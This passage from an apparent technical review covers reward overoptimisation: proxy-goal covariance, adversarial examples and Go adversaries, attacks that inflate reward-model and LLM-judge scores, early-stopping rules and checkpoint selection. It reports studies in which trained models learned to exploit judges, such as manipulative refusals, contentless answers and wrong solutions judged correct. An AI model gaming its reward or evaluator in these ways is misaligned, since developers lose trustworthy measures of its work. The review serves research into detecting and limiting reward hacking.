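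A small sample can miss the problem when bad answers are rare. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) describes a model that writes bad answers with a small probability ε, and a judge that scores them γ points above good ones, so the covariance between score and true quality is negative from the start. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, somebody who labels 100 of the base policy's answers has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones. When the optimisation pressure λ is 1, 2.7 per cent of answers are bad, but at λ = 5 the share is 60 per cent. A developer who tried light pressure first might notice nothing wrong, even though training against this judge does harm at every level of pressure.

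Dandapanthula and colleagues propose correcting the judge before training starts, using labelled answers drawn from a distribution that favours what the model might write after training. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of the user, this reduced reward hacking, while corrections based on the base policy's answers left it in place. The method would also help in Gans's example, where the base policy's covariance is favourable and the dangerous answer is rare until training makes it common.

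Even an accurate estimate of the starting covariance isn't enough to predict when a real training run will go wrong. *SimHack* (2026) measures the first training step at which at least half of a model's outputs exploit the reward. Some models that exploited the reward more before training took longer to reach that point than models that had hardly exploited it at all, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training settings. Exact reweighting would smoothly raise the probability of every high-scoring answer, but a real run can only reward answers that the model generates. A rare exploit may therefore have no effect for hundreds of steps, then spread quickly once the model has generated it a few times.

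Learning can also carry over from one prompt to another. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that under exact reweighting, two answers to a prompt with the same score keep the same relative odds. So if a checker only accepts or rejects answers, the proportion of cheats among the accepted answers to each prompt can't change. In a real network, prompts share parameters, which the paper finds can either suppress or amplify cheating. The covariance within each prompt may then be a poor guide, because a trick that earns reward on one prompt can become more common on others where it does harm.

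*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting the gap between proxy and goal under the base policy separately from any increase during training, because an exploit can be present from the beginning. Measuring the gap requires a common scale for proxy and goal, which most learned reward models don't have, so the paper also recommends reporting both scores on their own. A developer who has both scores for several early checkpoints can see directly whether the first steps of training helped.

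## Learned classifiers and reward models under small attacks

Researchers who attack neural networks often measure optimisation pressure by how much they change an input, rather than by KL divergence. By that measure, a network can fail under almost no pressure. An image classifier's output is a learned proxy for what a picture shows, and a reward model's score is also a learned proxy. If a change too small to see can fool a classifier, even light optimisation against a reward model might be unsafe.

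### Pictures that networks misclassify

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network choose another label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, and called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. For the image classifier AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People could hardly see the difference, but the network labelled pictures of quite different things as ostriches.

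Random changes caused far fewer errors. One small network misclassified every handwritten digit after deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058, but only 5 per cent after random noise of 0.3, about five times as large.

Szegedy and colleagues used an optimisation routine with many steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one step is often enough. The gradient of the network's error gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the error larger. Their method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

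change = ε · sign(gradient of the error).

An ε of 0.007, the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image, changed how the network GoogLeNet classified a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues used larger changes on whole sets of small images:

| Images | Network | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Simple linear classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
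| Handwritten digits | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Small photographs | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

People can see a change of 0.25 but can still read the digits easily. For larger photographs, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent for one-step changes of 2 to 32 brightness levels, so the smallest change in that range already caused most of the errors.

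### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n input values, and every weight is either w or −w. An attacker who knows the signs can change each value by ε in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds εw, so the score rises by εwn.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of εw√n. The chosen change therefore shifts the total √n times as much as a typical random one, although both alter every value by the same amount.

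A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel, so the chosen change is about 388 times as strong as random noise of the same size. If one brightness step in the chosen directions is just enough to flip the label, random noise would typically need about 388 steps, more than the 255 available in an ordinary digital image.

The chosen change is a small distance from the original input, but its direction is highly selected. Moving from a uniform distribution over all 2ⁿ sign patterns to a single pattern takes n ln 2 nats of KL divergence, or about 104,000. Achieving a tenth of the full effect takes about 750 nats. Picking the best of 1,000 random patterns takes 5.9 nats and would achieve less than 1 per cent of the full effect. An attacker with the gradient doesn't need such a search, because one calculation shows whether to raise or lower each value.

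Later work contradicts the linear explanation's assumption that networks are linear around each picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that a picture and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. But the √n argument requires only that the small effects mostly add up, which can happen in a network that is not strictly linear.

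Goodfellow and colleagues' training experiments also suggest that the direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. The maxout network still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial digits after training on digits with random noise, while a larger version trained on adversarial digits misclassified 17.9 per cent.

### Four kinds of budget

An attack can be small by one measure and large by another, so a claim about a "small budget" has to specify which of these it limits:

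- **Distance:** how far the result is from the starting point, in brightness, edited words or nats.
- **Gradient steps:** how many times the attacker updates the input, or the model that writes it.
- **Queries:** how many times the attacker sees the proxy's output.
- **Compute:** all the calculation involved, including any needed to train an attacking model.

The one-step attack on a picture is small by all four measures only because the attacker can calculate a gradient inside the network. An attacker who could see only the score of a linear classifier could find the same change by altering one value at a time, but would need 150,529 queries for the colour image above, including one for the original, to move it exactly the same distance.

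### Go programs that lose to weak players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches possible continuations before it plays. Wang and colleagues trained other networks, called adversaries, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights, and the adversaries could make only legal moves.

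The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that ran without search and was about as strong as a top-100 European player. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, using less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. This adversary let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. It won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they won by exploiting specific weaknesses in KataGo rather than by being better at Go.

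These compute budgets are small only compared with KataGo's, which was more than 15,000 GPU-days. Fourteen per cent of that is about 2,100 GPU-days.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues also put a copy through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and built a program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. The new programs usually beat the adversaries they had trained against, but newly trained adversaries beat all three:

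| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move | Adversary's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 81% | 512 | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |

Retraining did increase the compute needed for an attack. When the retrained program searched four times as many positions, the adversary needed slightly more than four times as much compute to beat it. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily learn to handle. The programs had learned to resist particular versions of the attack without learning the principle behind them.

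### Inflating the scores of reward models and judges

An attacker can't change a text by a fraction of a word, so attacks on reward models edit whole characters and words, or write new text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, counted the edits. They took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones that the reward model had correctly scored lower. They then edited each bad answer, for up to 512 steps, until it outscored the good one. They repeated the test on a reward model that had learned from several kinds of manipulated text:

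| Type of edit | Success, ordinary training | Average steps | Success, adversarial training | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93% | 98 | 63% | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the gradient | 95% | 94 | 65% | 272 |
| Plausible swaps suggested by a language model | 99% | 49 | 97% | 83 |

The averages count every failed attack as 512 steps. Adversarial training made the first two attacks much harder, but against plausible swaps it mainly increased the number of edits needed.

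The attack made only dozens of edits, but it scored 256 versions of the text at each step, so an average of 49 steps took about 12,000 queries. Tamber and colleagues also varied the query budget in attacks on a model that scores web passages for a search engine. With up to about 8,000 queries, the attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time against the ordinary model and 9 per cent against an adversarially trained one. With up to about 131,000 queries, the rates were almost 100 and 78 per cent. A developer who ran only the smaller test would greatly overestimate how well adversarial training protects against a more persistent attacker.

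Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, set no limit on distance. They trained a language model to raise the score of a leading reward model, with a fixed substitution that turned everything the language model wrote into nonsense before it was scored. The attack used only the reward model's scores. With two different substitutions, 97.6 and 100 per cent of the resulting texts scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random nonsense never scored higher than those answers, so the high scores depended on the search. Kwa and colleagues' earlier search for overrated strings found no enormous scores in another reward model, but that may be due as much to their search method as to that model.

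Some language-model judges fail even when no one searches for inputs that fool them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that judge whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. The test used ten fixed responses that contained no solution, such as stock opening phrases. On one set of general questions, Llama3-70B marked these responses correct 66 per cent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51 per cent, GPT-4o 10 per cent and Claude 4 under 1 per cent.

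They then trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 contentless openings labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the ten responses on that set, although one still accepted some of them about 5 per cent of the time on another. None of the ten were in the added examples, so the defence also worked on new phrases, but it covers only one narrow kind of attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests 15 attacks and 8 defences on model-based judges and finds no defence that is best on robustness, usefulness and cost together.

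### Does ordinary training find these inputs?

An attacker looks for inputs that are both bad and highly scored. Ordinary training looks only for high scores, and may find good answers first. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared the two. Their attacker earned reward for a high score from the target reward model and a low score from a second one. For the comparison, they trained an ordinary policy for three times as many steps as gave the best results. An attack counted as successful if the target model preferred its answer to another that human judges thought better:

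| Target reward model | Success of the overtrained policy | Success of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% |

The judges rated only 50 answers for each method, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. In a similar test with a simulated judge, the overtrained policy often still wrote good answers, with minor faults such as excessive formatting. High attack rates therefore show that a determined search can find bad answers with high scores, but not how often ordinary training will find them.

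Many attack strings are also extremely unlikely to appear during training. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) puts the perplexity of strings found with gradients at between a million and 100 million, and argues that a real policy would never write them. A perplexity of a million means that a language model gives each token a probability of about one in a million on average. A policy that always wrote one particular ten-token string with that perplexity would be about 138 nats from its base policy, which is an enormous KL divergence for a change of a few words. Zhang and colleagues avoided this obstacle because their substitution made the attacker's first outputs nonsense, whereas ordinary training starts from readable text.

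Ordinary training can expose simpler flaws. Zhao and colleagues discovered theirs when such a run collapsed and the policy began giving contentless answers of under 30 tokens, which the judge accepted.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more elaborate strategy that emerged without an attacker. They trained small language models for up to 1,200 steps, using judges that reason before scoring. One model learned to refuse requests in a way that its judge scored highly. The strategy also worked on the larger "gold" judge, which was supposed to measure true quality, and on GPT-4.1, which rated the model's creative writing above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues had already instructed their judges to guard against manipulative answers. An experiment like Gao's, which relies on a gold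 model to reveal the decline, would have missed this failure and recorded an improvement.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured what makes the difference. For a given type of empty answer, let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that are of this type, and f the share of them that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded cheats per step is

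exposure = 256 · p · f.

If 1.2 per cent of responses are of this type and the judge accepts 65 per cent of them, the exposure is about 2. An untouched policy gave 19 answers of any of the 14 types in almost 175,000 responses. Its exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted all 19, and the policy did not learn to cheat in 300 steps.

Lyu and colleagues then added varying amounts of examples of the 14 types to the policy's earlier training data. On hard problems, 12 of 21 runs learned to cheat. The first type to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. No type with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs, and the types that spread had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before doing so. On easy problems, no run learned to cheat, probably because correct answers were common and an accepted cheat gained less by comparison.

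A limit on training steps can therefore protect a developer whose policy rarely cheats at the start. At an exposure of 0.03, the policy would need about 8,000 steps to collect even 234 rewards, unless the early ones made cheating more common. But the model was small, the training runs were short, and the measure covers only types of cheating that somebody has thought to look for. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one type by rule, and the policy learned another each time.

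Adversarial training of the reward model also delays the failure. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but the method took three times as much computation in total, and in their simulated test the best result was only slightly better. Policies trained with Tamber and colleagues' robust reward models stayed closer to the base policy. Under a weak KL penalty, a language model judged their answers better than those from policies trained with the ordinary reward model in 46 per cent of comparisons and worse in 43 per cent. Under a stronger penalty, the figures were 46 and 40 per cent, and the remaining comparisons in both cases were ties. These gains are small, and the judge may have weaknesses of its own.

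## Early stopping in small decision problems

If a model improves and then deteriorates during training, a developer can avoid the decline by stopping in time. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a developer has to know to do this reliably. They studied decision problems small enough for a computer to find the best policy for any reward, so they could compare proxy and goal at every level of optimisation pressure.

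### Policies as points in a region

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of a series of decisions. It has states, such as the squares of a grid, and actions, such as moving left or right. The current state and the action taken determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies the probability of each action in each state.

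A policy's discounted frequency for a state-action pair is how often it takes that action in that state, counting an event t steps from the start as γᵗ. If γ is 0.9, the frequencies for all pairs add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of each pair's frequency multiplied by its reward. If a policy has a frequency of 7 for a pair that earns 1 point and 3 for a pair that earns 0.2 points, its expected total reward is 7 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 7.6.

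A policy's frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a region with flat sides, whose corners are the policies that never choose at random. Every reward is a linear function on this region, so it rises at a constant rate in one direction, like height on a tilted board. The angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's measures how much the two disagree, and when it is zero they rank all policies identically.

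### A rhombus

With two states and two actions, the region is flat and has at most four corners. Suppose it is a rhombus with corners at (−1, 0), (1, 1), (3, 0) and (1, −1), and training starts from a policy at (0, 0). The proxy is x + y and the goal is y, so the angle between them is 45°.

Training follows steepest ascent, which always moves in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to take a roughly similar path. Here it runs straight to the corner at (1, 1), then along the edge to (3, 0):

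| Point on the path | Proxy, x + y | Goal, y | A different goal, x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

At (1, 1), moving further in the proxy's direction would leave the region. The proxy can still rise along the edge, where each unit of y given up gains two units of x. It reaches its maximum at (3, 0), where the goal is back at 0.

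This failure can happen without heavy-tailed errors or anyone gaming the proxy. Both reward functions stay the same, and the goal starts to fall only because a constraint forces the path to turn. Until the turn, the goal is exactly half the proxy, so light pressure doesn't make the proxy less informative along this path, contrary to the claim that any use for control does. After the turn, the goal is 3 minus the proxy.

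The final policy is no worse than the first, so this is overoptimisation without harm in the strict sense. If training had started at (0, 0.2), it would still have ended at (3, 0), and the final policy would have been worse than the first.

In larger problems the path meets many boundaries. If it starts inside the region and the angle between proxy and goal is below 90°, the first stretch always raises the goal. This angle condition plays the same role as a positive covariance in language-model training. Some later turns are harmless, but Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the path turns further from the proxy's direction. The goal therefore becomes more likely to fall as the pressure increases.

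### The stopping rule

Suppose the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, and the developer knows that the goal's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. In the worst case the path and the goal lie on opposite sides of the proxy, φ + θ apart. The goal can fall only if this sum exceeds 90°. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

gain in the proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) · ‖R‖,

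where ‖R‖ is the rate at which the proxy rises in its own direction.

In the rhombus, ‖R‖ is √2 (about 1.41), and with θ at 45° the threshold is 1. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second gains only 0.45, so the rule stops training at (1, 1), where the goal is highest.

The rule guarantees that the goal never falls during training, provided the true angle is no larger than θ. The developer doesn't have to know which way the goal points, but the rule can forgo reward as a result, as the table's last column shows. If the goal were x instead of y, its angle to the proxy would also be 45°, so the rule would stop at the same corner, with a third of the available reward. A developer who knows only the angle can't distinguish the two goals, and any step past the corner would make one of them worse.

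Karwowski and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. For rewards scaled to rise by 1 per unit of distance, the shortfall is at most the greatest width of the region minus the product of cos θ and the final policy's distance from the start. In the rhombus this limit is 4 − 1.41 × 0.71, or 3. The actual shortfall is 0 if the goal is y and 2 if it is x, so the bound is loose here.

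Training may stop too soon if the developer overestimates the angle θ, and the rule may offer no protection if the developer underestimates it. In the rhombus, any estimate between about 18° and 90° stops training at the right corner, but with an estimate below 18°, training continues to (3, 0).

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned and the amount of data behind it, or by having experts judge the goal directly. Either way, the rule needs evidence about the goal before training starts. It also needs the frequencies of states and actions, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large problems.

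They sketch a less wasteful version for a developer who can collect more evidence. When the stopping condition is met, the developer gathers evidence to improve the estimate of the goal, updates the proxy and the angle, and continues. They prove that this reaches the best policy for the goal if the angle shrinks towards zero with each update.

### How often the goal fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and MDPs with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each problem they drew a goal and a second reward at random, then mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They controlled the optimisation pressure by adjusting how random the policy was, using two methods that gave similar results.

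In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 combinations, the goal ended below its peak. This figure counts falls of any size, and small ones were much more common than large ones. It also depends on how Karwowski and colleagues sampled the rewards, so it doesn't indicate how often real proxies fail. In follow-up tests, the goal peaked at lower optimisation pressure and fell further when the angle between proxy and goal was larger. Falls were also larger for policies that gave more weight to the distant future, but the number of states made no significant difference.

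The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it often gave up a lot of reward compared with training to the end. These are the losses under one of the two methods:

| Type of problem | Average loss of goal reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids, rewards at random | 29% | 21% |
| Grids, rewards along a path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

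The early-stopping rule lost everything in some runs and gained more than 60 per cent in others. Even when the goal fell during full training, stopping early was not always better. According to a line fitted to those runs, stopping lost 39 per cent on average when the fall was tiny, and broke even only when the fall was about a fifth of the difference between the worst and best possible results. Individual runs varied widely around the line.

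Stopping early appeared to lose much less of the gain on Gao and colleagues' curves, where stopping at half the peak distance kept three-quarters or more of it. But that calculation assumes the developer knows where the peak is. Karwowski and colleagues' rule uses only the angle, so it has to stop before the goal could fall under any reward within that angle. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

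### What to watch in a language model

Developers can't calculate this angle for a language model in practice, so they need another signal for when to stop. The training score is the easiest to get, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that the goal may not have levelled off when the proxy has. In the rhombus, a developer who waited for the proxy to level off would end at (3, 0). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

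Karwowski and colleagues' rule uses a slowdown in the proxy's improvement, but it measures that slowdown per unit of distance and sets its threshold from what the developer knows about the goal. Stopping when the score levels off over training steps has neither advantage.

A step limit copied from an earlier run is also unreliable. *SimHack* finds that even runs with identical settings start exploiting the reward at different times. It uses a few completed runs to simulate new settings and predict when exploitation will begin. These predictions could at least help a developer decide when to start checking more often.

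The usual alternative is to test the model at intervals on data kept out of training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated a shared computing service that stops a training run after two consecutive declines in its test score and keeps the best earlier version. In 60 per cent of the simulated RLHF runs the true quality peaked and then fell, and in the rest it kept rising. They compared this rule with stopping all RLHF runs halfway and with stopping when the training loss levelled off:

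| Stopping rule | Deteriorating runs caught | Healthy runs stopped by mistake | Share of stopped runs that were deteriorating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in the test score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Halfway through training | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |

Training loss was a poor guide to when to stop because it levelled off at about the same time in healthy and deteriorating runs. Stopping after a single decline in the test score was too sensitive to noise, while a rule requiring four declines rarely stopped a run. Testing every 5 per cent of the run saved 24 per cent of the planned computation, while testing every 30 per cent saved less than 1 per cent. Late detection wastes computation but needn't reduce quality, because the service has kept the earlier version.

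These figures show that two declines are enough to recognise a fall in a noisy series. Zhang and colleagues assumed in their simulation that test scores follow the goal, so the figures are not evidence that real test scores do.

There is some evidence that early stopping helps in actual training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained against the same kind of reward model without early stopping, and to one trained with a KL penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy can move, even when moving further would help.

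*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to earn approval from an evaluating model that had no answer key. Accuracy improved, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Stopping when accuracy on separate questions declined would have avoided the collapse but left the evaluator's weakness in place. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. A developer with a few reliable answers may therefore do better to use some of them in the reward, as long as others remain for testing.

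*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the need for separate test data. It chooses among a model's saved checkpoints by averaging the logged training rewards on the samples the model was most uncertain about. This matched or beat selection with validation data. The method could work well when the reward is correct and the main difficulty is noise or poor generalisation, but it can't detect a reward that is wrong on those same samples.

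### The test score becomes a proxy too

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest test score is selecting on that score, as in best-of-n sampling. Choosing among 20 checkpoints applies only about 2 nats of optimisation pressure to the test score, far less than training may apply to the reward. Early stopping therefore limits optimisation of the reward by lightly optimising a second proxy, the test score.

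Even this light selection makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints would each answer half of all questions correctly, and the developer tests each on 500 questions. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the chosen checkpoint would appear about 4 points better than it is. With 36 questions, it would appear about 16 points better. Checkpoints from one run share many of their mistakes, so the actual overstatement should be smaller.

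Verma chose a checkpoint using about 36 questions from each of two datasets, on which it scored 66.7 and 41.7 per cent. With 500 questions from each, the scores fell to 55.6 and 35.0 per cent. Verma now treats 500 questions per dataset as the minimum for choosing a checkpoint. Even at that size, two evaluations of Verma's best search model gave averages of 30.8 and about 23.1 per cent. Verma has not yet explained the difference, but the model ranked first in both.

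*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this kind of overstatement by splitting the test questions in two, choosing a checkpoint on one half, and scoring it on both. The difference between the gains on the two halves shows how much the choice inflated the result.

Errors that the test shares with the training reward are more dangerous than noise, because training has already pushed the model towards them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* distinguishes new inputs from new evaluators for this reason. New questions marked by the same biased judge can show that a model has memorised its training cases, but not that it has learned to exploit the judge.

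*PragReST* (2026) selected checkpoints on freshly generated questions, but scored the answers with the same judge that had supplied the training reward. If the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors, this selection would have favoured the checkpoint that exploited them most. The final results came from separate benchmarks.

Questions held out for testing can also share a flaw with the development data. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a stronger model repeatedly rewrote the software that guides an AI agent. The paper withheld several types of task in a household simulation from this search, and the agent still did almost perfectly on them. The stronger model had supplied knowledge specific to the benchmark, so success on the withheld tasks was poor evidence of a general improvement.

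The pressure grows if a developer uses one test set for many decisions. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the effect over 200 rounds in which a language model proposed changes to a program for classifying land cover. The simplest method accepted whichever change most improved the score on a fixed test set. A separate set of 50,000 examples, which no method could use, showed how much the program had really improved:

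| Method and size of the reused test set | Real improvement | Overstatement by the reused set | Useless or harmful changes accepted in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best score, 2,000 examples | 7.04 points | 0.43 points | 75 |
| Accept the best score, 10,000 examples | 7.19 points | 0.15 points | 71 |
| Sun and colleagues' method, 2,000 examples | 7.02 points | 0.05 points | 0 |

Sun and colleagues' method tells the language model only whether a change was accepted, not the score. It also requires stronger evidence as decisions accumulate, because even a series of yes-or-no answers reveals something about the test set.

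Reusing the test set overstated progress and let through useless changes, but the final program was as good as the one the stricter method produced. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses why reusing benchmarks often does less damage than worst-case theory allows. But when its AI agents could see individual validation examples and were told to maximise the score aggressively, they found tricks that worked only on those examples.

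A developer who stops one training run makes far fewer decisions than Sun and colleagues' program did in 200 rounds. The number of decisions rises quickly when the developer also uses the test set to choose the penalty, the reward model and the next experiment. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends keeping a final test set that has influenced none of these choices.

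## A robot planner and the limits of capped search

Early stopping limits a single training run. A robot that plans by searching against a learned reward optimises again at every step, so its designer has to decide how strongly each search should optimise that reward. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how this choice affected simulated robots and worked out when a planner should not search at all.

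### How the planner works

The planner uses a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It starts from a *cloned policy*, which imitates recorded behaviour and acts as the base policy. At each step:

1. The cloned policy supplies a plan of 20 actions, and the planner makes 256 copies with random noise added.
2. The planner simulates each copy and adds up the learned reward along the way to get the plan's score.
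3. Each plan gets a weight proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the *temperature*.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the weighted average plan, then starts again from its new position.

The temperature T is the inverse of λ in soft best-of-n, so a lower T means harder search. A very high T weights all plans equally, which amounts to no search. Bakshi and Bose call T = 3 gentle search and T = 0.01 hard search.

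The reward model learned from pairs of short recordings, with the better recording in each pair labelled. The planner simulated its plans with the test's true physics, so it couldn't fail by mispredicting how the robot would move.

### What harder search did

Two of the tasks were simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 2,000 comparisons each from crowd workers. In the others a robot arm opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. The arm's labels were mostly artificial, but Bakshi and Bose also labelled some pairs themselves without seeing the true ranking. The table shows the true reward per episode:

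| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no planner | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 artificial | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 artificial | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search did harm in the strict sense in all five rows, since the robot would have done better without the planner. With human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Hopper is less clear, because hard search hurt even with the true reward. The planner planned only 20 steps ahead, and the robot tended to fall over later than that. On the window task, search helped at every strength.

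Bakshi and Bose also plotted performance against the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. A curve of the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula fitted each task fairly well. Performance peaked at about 1.4 nats on HalfCheetah and about 1 on Hopper. With 500 labels, performance on the drawer and plate tasks fell as soon as the weights moved away from equal. Moving away from equal weights initially improved performance on the drawer task once there were around 1,200 labels, but 2,000 labels were still too few for this to happen on the plate task.

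The usual check on a reward model did not reveal the problem. The human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs that the labeller could tell apart, and the reward model trained on them had the best accuracy on held-out pairs. But the labeller had called 55 of the 300 pairs ties. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the 245 decided pairs, it never opened the drawer, even when those pairs were ordered by true reward. The planner has to choose between similar plans, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest.

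The correlation between score and true reward across the planner's own proposals is a better check than accuracy on held-out pairs. The reward model trained on 500 artificial labels ranked about 88 per cent of those pairs correctly, but its correlation was only 0.07. Performance on the drawer task got worse from the start, even though the correlation was positive. Bakshi and Bose measured the correlation in situations the cloned policy reaches, and hard search took the arm into other situations, where the model ranked plans less well.

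### When search can guarantee a gain

Let e be the error in a plan's score, and σ the standard deviation of e across the proposals. An error that all plans share makes no difference to the choice. Let w be a plan's weight relative to equal weighting, so w is 256 for a plan that gets all the weight. The distance the planner has moved is

s = √(average of (w − 1)²),

which is the square root of the *chi-squared divergence*. The scored gain differs from the true gain by the average of (w − 1) times the error's departure from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed σ times s, so

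true gain ≥ scored gain − σs.

For a planner that picks at random among the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). If the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the guarantees are roughly:

| Plans kept, of 256 | s | Scored gain | Guaranteed gain if σ = 0.5 | Guaranteed gain if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.40 | −0.47 |
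| 16 | 3.9 | 1.95 | 0.02 | −1.92 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 2.83 | −5.2 | −13.1 |

The last column illustrates the no-search threshold. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores do, no way of weighting the plans guarantees a gain, and equal weights give the best guarantee. Below that threshold, some intermediate amount of search is best. These guarantees are for the worst case, in which the largest errors fall on exactly the plans the search favours, so a negative guarantee does not mean that the search is expected to do harm.

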